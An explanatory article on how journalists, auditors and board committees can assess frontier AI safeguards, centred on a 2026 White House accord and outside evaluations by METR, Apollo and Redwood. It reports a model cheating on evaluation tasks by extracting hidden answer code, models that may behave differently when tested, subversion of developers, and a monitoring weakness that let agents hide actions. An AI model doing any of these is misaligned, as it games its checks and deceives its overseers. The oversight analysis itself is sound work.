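# How the public can assess AI safeguards alongside audits and board oversight

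## What auditors, boards and the public can each check

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, use many safeguards and make public claims about them, such as that a chatbot will refuse to help with a nerve agent or that staff review suspicious accounts. The developers also do much of the checking. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they test their own models and publish their own assessments. On September 29, 2026, six companies agreed with President Trump to bring in outside auditors and have board committees oversee the results.

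Public assessment is the judging of AI safeguards by journalists, independent researchers or groups of ordinary citizens whom the developer has not hired. How much auditors, boards or the public can find out depends partly on their relationship with the company and partly on which safeguard they are examining.

### Kinds of safeguard

Most users have seen a model decline a request because it was trained to. After a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, the developer trains it further with examples and ratings that reward it for declining certain requests. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It produces a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what the user sends or what the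 main model is about to return, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. A developer can tighten a filter overnight without retraining the main model. Trained refusals and filters are hard for users to tell apart because both may produce a polite refusal. An outside tester whose request is blocked therefore often can't tell which safeguard stopped it.

Monitoring mostly works after the fact. The developer logs what users ask and what its models do, runs automated checks on the logs and has staff review anything flagged. It may then cut off an account's access. Access limits determine who can use what. A company can reserve a capability for customers it has vetted. It can also guard the model's weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without the filters and train the refusals away. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of voluntary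 commitments, companies promised to restrict the weights of unreleased models to staff whose jobs require them.

Companies use containment before release, while they are still finding out what a model can do. Testers run the model in an isolated computing environment so that anything harmful it attempts has no effect outside that environment. Company procedures are the least technical kind of safeguard. They set out who may approve a release, which test result would block it, and whom an engineer calls in an emergency. The public can't discover weak procedures by using a chatbot.

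### Existence, performance and response

Checking a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous pathogens means finding out whether it exists, whether it works and who acts when it fails. Each question needs different evidence. An engineer can use records and configuration to show that the filter is on, for which products and since when. Finding out how well it works takes testing, and the result depends on which attacks were tried, in what language and with how much effort, and on how many harmless biology questions the filter wrongly blocks. Showing who acts takes a dated record that someone reported the failure, someone with authority heard of it, an engineer changed the filter and a tester tried the attack again.

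A good answer to one question does not imply a good answer to the others. A company may have built an excellent filter but never enabled it for one of its products, or it may run the filter on every product but have nobody reading the alerts. A statement such as "we have robust safeguards against biological misuse" mainly addresses whether safeguards exist.

### The White House accord of September 29, 2026

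The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page. (The administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording, under which each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

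1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and sees that the company fixes any problems.
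3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal and external checkers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The words "operating as intended" matter because the intention is the company's own. If a developer sets its pathogen filter too loosely, the filter operates as intended every time it lets a borderline request through. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used a similar measure when he explained the accord. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes him as saying the goal is confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Three months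 before the accord, Cofone (2026) made a similar complaint in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, arguing that providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but as the National Law Review explains, it creates no legal requirement or penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor should use, what the auditor must report or whether the public will see any of it. It also does not specify what a board committee must do when it learns of a serious problem. The signatories acknowledged that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A few weeks before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become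 Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warned against treating such arrangements as permanent, since the likely result is a decade of promises with no enforceable accountability.

In July 2023, seven companies made broader voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including outside attack-testing, rewards for people who report flaws and published reports on major new models. Fortune (2023) observed that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord gives those jobs to an external auditor and a board committee, but it does not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

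The White House announced a timetable later, after administration officials met the companies on December 3, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. This order is a little odd, because an auditor could be under contract for a month before the company has settled the minimum standards that an audit would ordinarily measure it against.

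State law may eventually require more. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that Illinois has passed a law on safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has many of the same elements.

### Audits and evaluations

The accord lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", but the two do different jobs. An evaluator tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, an outside group might send a model two thousand dangerous requests, disguised in various ways, and report that the model complied with forty. That result doesn't settle whether forty is acceptable. An auditor starts with stated criteria, gathers evidence on whether the company's systems or practices meet them, and reaches a conclusion. The evidence may well include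 the evaluation, along with interviews, logs and records of what the company did about the forty failures.

Evaluations and audits can each mislead when one is used in place of the other. A company cannot pass an evaluation that has no pass mark, so if a press release says a model "passed" outside evaluation, readers have reason to ask who chose the threshold. An audit without testing can confirm that a filter's paperwork is in order even if the filter does not work. Under the December timetable, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This adds to the confusion because monitoring is continuous, which makes it closer to the internal team's job than to an audit.

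### What each party can see and compel

The main groups that carry out public assessment are journalists, independent researchers and citizen bodies. Journalists work from documents, court and government files, and sources, and they can use a product as any member of the public can. Independent researchers, who work in universities, in nonprofits or on their own, mostly have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a system and read its outputs but can't see its internals. Citizen bodies act for the general public. In citizens' assemblies, residents chosen by lot question experts and make recommendations. Other citizen bodies include consumer organizations, and community groups that test products in their own language or line of work.

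| Party | What it can see | Whom it answers to | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor or evaluator | The systems, records and staff that its agreement with the company opens to it | The company that hires it; under the accord it reports to the board committee | Nothing under the accord, though it can withhold a favorable conclusion or resign |
| Board safety committee | Reports from the internal team and the auditor, and other company records on request | The full board and, through it, the shareholders | Repairs, delays and further tests, within the powers the board gives it |
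| Journalists | Published documents, court and government records, the released product, whatever insiders tell them | Editors and readers, and the courts if they defame someone | Some government records, through freedom-of-information laws; nothing from a private company |
| Independent researchers | The released product's outputs; internals only where a developer publishes the weights or grants special access | Employers, funders and peer reviewers; the developer's terms of use also constrain them | Nothing |
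| Citizen bodies | The released product, their members' own experience, the testimony of experts and companies willing to appear | Their members, or the authority that convened them | Usually nothing; a convening authority may promise a formal reply |

The last column shows that the external auditor has little more power than outsiders. Only the board committee can order a repair, and what it knows comes largely from people the company employs or pays. Outsiders can also draw on the powers of others. Crowell & Moring lists private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators and congressional committees among those now investigating harms from AI. Several of them can legally require companies to hand over documents, and a well-supported public finding may give them a reason to do so.

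Outsiders can check some safeguards much more easily than others. Refusals and filters are part of the released product, so anyone with an account can test them. A researcher can test some access limits by applying for access under conditions that should lead to rejection. Monitoring is nearly invisible from outside, except when a company closes an account. Containment and company procedures leave little trace in the product, so the public learns of them mainly from company documents, official inquiries and insiders who talk.

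### What the polls measure

American polls from the weeks around the accord give some idea of what the public wants. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 86% of respondents favored independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The results came out one day after the signing, so respondents can hardly have been judging the accord. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on October 8 a survey of U.S. adults by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

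A poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, conducted in October through Ipsos' standing KnowledgePanel, addressed a particular safeguard more closely. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% of Americans surveyed saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities across partisan groups. While 57% called AI bad for society, views of its effect on their own lives were more favorable, with 50% saying it is good for them and 49% bad.

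These figures measure worry and a wish for supervision, and are at best indirect evidence about trust in AI companies. A person may want independent standards for airlines and still be willing to fly. The question's wording probably also raised the 86% figure, because "independent safety standards" sounds attractive when no tradeoffs are mentioned. The polls do suggest that a company's own assurance is unlikely to satisfy most people.

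### Whether outsiders should judge safeguards at all

Zuckerberg presented the accord as a way to give the American people and customers confidence. The public needs evidence for that confidence, and the National Law Review warns that without published reports, people may have to take the companies' word that they passed. Each company also picks and pays its auditor. The review can still have value, but readers have reason to want a second source.

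Outsiders can also choose their own questions. An auditor examines what the engagement covers, against criteria that the company may have helped to write. A Navajo-speaking nurse who tries a medical chatbot in her own language isn't limited to that scope, and may well find a failure that nobody inside the company thought to look for. The developers partly conceded this in 2023, when they accepted in their commitments to the Biden White House that weaknesses may remain even after robust attack-testing, and promised to reward outsiders who find and report them.

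One serious objection to relying on public tests is that outsiders have limited access. A researcher who gets a model to give a forbidden answer has shown that the model failed to refuse and the filters missed it, but not that the attempt would have gone unnoticed, since monitoring might have flagged the account within the hour. She may not even know which version of the model she tested. Failing to break a safeguard proves even less, because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded, and a handful of attempts gives little information about how often the safeguard fails.

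Poor access leads outsiders to raise false alarms. A reporter may write about a frightening chemical recipe that a chemist would find useless, and the story can lead the company to block legitimate questions or readers to dismiss the next warning. Expert review before publication would catch many such errors. Auditors can also make mistakes, including giving false reassurance, and few people can notice these if the report stays confidential. When a claim of failure is public, others can repeat the test. They need no internal access to confirm that a specific attack works, provided the company has not changed the product in the meantime. Repeating the attack some weeks after reporting it also partly answers the question of who acts, because outsiders can see whether it still works.

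The hardest objection to answer is that public assessment can reveal hazardous details. A tester can publish proof of a defect in most products without helping anyone cause harm, but the most convincing proof that a safeguard against weapons advice has failed is the advice itself, or the exact wording that produces it. Even the 2023 commitments to publish test results made an exception for dangerous capabilities that a company could not responsibly disclose. Testers can describe the type of attack in public and give the working version only to the developer, but readers must then take the tester's word, which public assessment was supposed to make unnecessary. For a few subjects, above all biological weapons, it may be right to leave detailed testing to people with security clearances and have outsiders ask whether it took place and what the company did about the results.

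## How to read an independent audit of an AI developer

When outsiders can't test a safeguard themselves, they depend on accounts by people who could. Several such accounts appeared in 2026, though few were audits in the strict sense of a conclusion measured against stated criteria. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and did much of this work, has been wary of the word. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR hasn't intended to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Press coverage often says "audit" anyway, and a reader can put the same eight questions to an audit or an evaluation:

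1. Which claim did the outsiders test?
2. On which model, and on what dates?
3. What could they see?
4. How long did they have?
5. Who paid them?
6. Who could edit the text?
7. What did the company remove?
8. What did nobody examine?

The order saves time. If a study tested a different model from the one on sale, it hardly matters how generous the access was.

### The claim

A good audit starts from a claim that could turn out to be false. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, examine four such claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces them. They concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. OpenAI claims that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring it out, that models haven't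 attempted it during use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a search of the logs that finds no attempts means very little if subversive reasoning would leave no trace in them. A reader of Apollo's reports should therefore check what it concluded about detectability before relying on a report that no attempts were found.

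METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, mostly measured what the model could do and gave less attention to whether it behaves as its developers want. METR concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. This is a finding that the model lacks an ability. It doesn't show that the model's safeguards are sound, because METR did not set out to test most of them.

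METR's main conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol rested partly on data from OpenAI, the model's developer. METR is open about this, but a reader who stops at the conclusion won't know it. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, for instance by extracting hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400). When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

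### The model and the dates

Developers often keep adjusting their safeguards after outside testers have finished, up to the day of release. That happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round a safeguard) for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested GPT-5.5 but could not properly run the tests needed to verify this. Nobody independent of OpenAI could vouch for the version that went on sale.

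A study's limits may also appear in a footnote. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and METR's review of it, made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes in a footnote that the review therefore doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Citing the review as evidence about Anthropic's models in general would overlook this limit.

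An audit should state at the top which dates it covers, because the system it describes may change before the findings are published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by giving its assessment window as February 16 to March 16. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes another exercise, in which METR and a second safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. When the public summary came out on October 22, the version they had assessed was at least three months old.

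Some delay in publishing is unavoidable, and companies need time to repair flaws before they are made public, but delay limits how long a published conclusion stays useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired once those assumptions no longer hold.

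### Access and time

Evaluators with the least access see what a customer sees. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR somewhat more: the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it produces before answering) and answers to a questionnaire. Deeper access may include training data, source code, internal monitoring logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

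An audit's depth matters partly because a model may notice that someone is testing it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently after release. METR saw signs of such awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. It still took some reassurance from the model's rather open cheating, reasoning that a company able to catch this behavior would probably catch worse. If a later model shows no such behavior, it may have improved or may have learned to hide it. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

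Conversations with staff are a separate kind of access. Employees know which monitor keeps breaking and which test their colleagues privately distrust, while an outsider may not know to ask for the relevant log. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

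A careful evaluator also separates what it saw from what the company told it. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it listed the unpublished evidence it had read, including an unredacted internal review and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions its assessment would depend on, and disclosed that it couldn't yet publish the answers. A list like this helps readers tell which parts of a conclusion rest on the company's word.

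The time spent on an audit is easier to compare. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks, about six person-weeks in total. Apollo's pilot puts six people inside the company for four months, or roughly a hundred person-weeks if all of them work on it full time. In a longer study, evaluators can design their own tests, find that some are faulty and run those again.

Short studies can still be useful, though mainly when they find something. The two researchers at OpenAI found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. In a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic before that, a single METR staff member attacked part of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several there too.

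### Editing and redaction

A report published under an evaluator's name may still have needed the developer's approval. METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol begins by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. METR says it understood informally that the review was for confidential information, and that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or its tone. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on unpublished information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public can rely on.

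That disclosure helps readers distinguish what happened from what could have happened. A company may never misuse a right of approval, but an evaluator who knows about it may soften a sentence before anyone asks. Readers cannot see such edits, so the contract terms matter even when everyone behaved well.

Redactions do less damage when readers know about them. After the July exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary can't tell whether what was left out is computer code or a more worrying conclusion. In the four-company pilot, by contrast, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

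Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall between these. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule partly protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also lets the company keep an awkward fact unpublished when no record confirms it. A mention of a declined attestation in Apollo's reports is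 worth looking for, since it may be the only public sign of such a fact.

### What nobody examined

Good evaluators list what they left out. Apollo has promised that its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. If an audit has no such list, a reader can make one by comparing the audit's conclusion with the company's public claim.

Audits often don't verify that the developer fixed the problems they found. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this when they published. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the weaknesses existed but much weaker evidence that they are gone. OpenAI's claim also covers only vulnerabilities "affecting its production safeguards", so there may be others it hasn't patched.

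### Four arrangements from 2026

The table applies the questions to METR's June evaluation, the METR and Redwood pilot, and two arrangements for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working within a developer with access to its systems and staff. Payment is discussed separately below. The terms of METR's team at Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the limits on Apollo's access come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

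| Question | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July–August) | METR at Anthropic (announced October) | Apollo at OpenAI (announced November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model falls short of a "Critical" ability to improve AI | Internal monitoring catches misbehaving agents | No single claim; METR can assess risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion and its detection |
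| Model and dates | Final and "railfree" versions; published June 26 | Monitoring system as of July 21 or earlier | Anthropic's models and practices generally | Selected models and periods agreed with OpenAI |
| Access | Queries, raw chain of thought, questionnaire answers | Internal code, documents and some technical staff; escorted, on OpenAI's devices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Relevant code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring records; approved staff |
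| People and time | Not stated in METR's summary | One researcher from each group, three weeks | Six people | Six people, four months |
| Who can edit | OpenAI had to approve the text | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can seek redactions and must attest to some statements by staff |
| What readers learn about removals | METR says its conclusions did not change | The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain their effect |
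| Left out | Most questions of alignment | Whether the repairs work | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods |

METR has the strongest publication rights at Anthropic. It can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. It also has the broadest remit, which makes its work harder to check. A reader can check Apollo's work against its four claims, but if METR's reports on Anthropic never discuss a particular safeguard, the reader may not be able to tell whether METR examined it and was satisfied or never examined it.

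Anthropic doesn't give these terms to everyone. CNA describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Only METR is in the top tier. The phrase "Anthropic's outside evaluators" is therefore too vague to be of much use. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It currently needs Anthropic's permission to publish on the subject the public is least able to test for itself, although Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

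OpenAI's other three arrangements also differ from Apollo's. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right, though the work may be useful. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and set its own priorities within the agreed access. It also plans another test of the monitoring systems, but the scope of that test was still under discussion in November. Transluce, another independent evaluator, will judge whether the safety tests that OpenAI runs after training are adequate.

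### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a shorthand for how much confidence an audit can support:

- AAL-1 was the best existing practice when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Auditors at this end of the scale lean heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
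- AAL-2 calls for more access to unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risk across the whole company. The proposal makes it the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction. Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. It is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.
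- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

The levels below the fourth leave open the possibility that the company deceives the auditor. An auditor at AAL-1 who received doctored logs might well never notice, and even an AAL-2 audit isn't guaranteed to rule out serious deception. Anyone who reads an audit today is therefore trusting the company to some degree, no matter how independent the auditor is.

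None of the four arrangements has an official level. By the proposal's descriptions, METR's June evaluation looks like AAL-1, and its team at Anthropic has access closer to what AAL-2 would require. The METR and Redwood pilot is hard to place because it combined deep access with a very narrow subject. A level measures confidence in the audit's findings, not the safety of the company, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude, with good evidence, that a safeguard is very poor.

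Under the proposal, auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI or the encouragement of self-harm. The arrangements in the table concentrate on unintended behavior and its detection, so a parent worried about a chatbot's effect on a teenager would learn little from any of them.

Readers can check an audit more quickly against a shorter list of conditions. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's announcement requires evaluators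 to have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The expertise must include being able to tell when an evaluation has failed, for example because the model only pretended to be aligned.

These lists overlap a good deal, but their differences are informative. METR's list includes private interviews, while OpenAI requires formal attestation before Apollo can publish what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently. Anthropic's own list includes the freedom to publish, but SecureBio's current terms fall short of that. According to Clubic, Anthropic explains that newer partners have narrower rights until they show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

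### The dispute over independence

Companies decide which outsiders to let in, and some also pay them. Clubic reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for the first phase of a partnership covering simulated attacks and tests of alignment and safeguards. Accenture and its AI business Faculty will do the work. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least a billion dollars in the field over five years. The direct payment is in tension with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Anthropic has said that a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

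An evaluator that is also a business partner has reasons to stay on good terms with the company, and a harsh report could cost it far more than one fee. Its findings may still be accurate. A reader might give full weight to any weakness Accenture reports, since it gains nothing by inventing one, and ask for more evidence when it reports no problems.

METR says it takes no money from the large AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should leave it under little pressure to please a paying client. Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that METR and Anthropic are too close because of their shared links to the AI safety movement. A shared outlook could lead both to worry about the same risks and neglect others. It is less clear that it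 would make METR lenient, since people in that movement tend to think the dangers are severe.

An auditor's independence may depend less on who funds it than on whose permission it needs. Even if METR refused all company funding, it would still need a company's consent to see that company's internal logs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels METR's model evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Evaluations of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models are labeled "Partnership", while a June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen is labeled "No company involvement". An evaluator that needs a company's invitation for its next project may soften its criticism, and a financial disclosure would not reveal this.

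Ownership can also affect an auditor's independence. Anthropic is in early talks about evaluation work with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and signed the White House accord, has bought Hugging Face. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Their many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted more auditing. Readers should know about this interest, though the arguments may still be right.

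OpenAI's critics have concentrated on access. On September 12, Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators and spoke of "employee-like access". Von Arx says the November agreements fall well short. The assessors have narrow scopes, only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed from its safety staff, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

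OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the program supports its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger September pledge.

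The lack of standards explains only part of the gap. Anthropic had no such standard to follow in October either, yet it gave METR wider access and firmer rights to publish. OpenAI had published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May, hoping to inform standards. Broader terms were therefore possible, but OpenAI chose narrower ones for its first phase. When the pilots end, OpenAI's decision to widen or keep those terms should make it clearer whether it was being cautious or retreating.

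The companies have a better argument about trade secrets. Evaluators may work for several competing developers, and what they learn at one could be very valuable to another. They are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. At Anthropic, METR's team works under binding agreements and doesn't share its material even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

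A source told Reuters that information AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to assess a model's risks. Model architecture, which Anthropic generally withholds from METR, may be an example. In the same week as METR's deal, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published, though one source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Allowing evaluators to say when information is missing, and how much it matters, seems a fair compromise because it does the company little harm and lets readers adjust their confidence.

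Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic can still choose its examiners and dismiss them, which a bank can't do.

### State laws and what the public will see

State law could take some of these choices away from the companies. Illinois's SB 315 concerns safety audits, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern those who carry out such checks. In their 2025 drafts, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency that would also take complaints about their misconduct. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily before a final vote, so the enacted text is the one to consult. The validation process that Crowell & Moring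 reports in California checks who does the work and does not establish that a particular audit was thorough.

The eight questions also apply to a statute. Readers can check which developers the law covers, how often they need an audit, and whether the auditor applies outside criteria or only checks that a company followed its own safety policy. Readers can also check whether the law requires publication, because if the report goes only to a state agency, the public may get a summary or nothing. Brundage and colleagues accept that the full report will usually go to the board, company executives and sometimes regulators, while everyone else reads a summary or redacted version.

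For now, what the public sees depends mostly on contracts and the companies' goodwill. On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. Apollo has promised two reports from its OpenAI pilot, one on the incentives that training creates and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. Goodfire says it will publish findings as its work proceeds. Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, but not until 2027.

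## How to check whether a board is overseeing safeguards

Under the White House accord, a committee of each company's directors is responsible for making sure broken safeguards get fixed. Directors meet in private and rarely explain their decisions, so outsiders have to judge a committee mainly by its powers, its members, and any evidence of its decisions that becomes public.

### What a safety committee can stop

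A board of directors can replace the chief executive and is legally responsible for overseeing the company's risks. It usually gives detailed work to small committees of directors. A safety committee would hear from the internal team, the outside auditor, and the managers who run the safeguards.

The committee's next step depends on the powers the board has given it. Some committees can only advise the full board, which may not meet until after a launch. A stronger committee can hold back a release until staff have fixed a problem or run another test. But developers use new models internally before selling them, and a committee that controls only releases can't stop engineers from giving an unreleased model access to the company's own systems.

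### Internal audit

Many directors work part-time and depend on senior managers for information. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that this information may be biased. For example, a head of research whose career would benefit from a launch may play down its risks. Schuett proposes an internal audit team, a permanent group of employees who assess how the company manages risk and report directly to the board. Senior managers see the findings but can't interfere with the work.

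If an internal audit team reported to the head of safety, its findings would reach directors only through someone who may have designed the safeguard being audited. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that estimate. For instance, a risk officer might report that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, while the head of internal audit adds that all the test requests were in English.

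Schuett wants a written charter to set out the team's responsibilities, scope, authority and reporting lines. If an engineer refuses to hand over records, the team can report the refusal to the board. If managers accept a risk that the head of the team considers too high, and talking to them doesn't resolve the disagreement, the head must take it to the board. The team can also run tests that no outsider could, such as asking an engineer to break a safety policy to see whether anyone notices. Employees who fear retaliation could take their concerns to the team.

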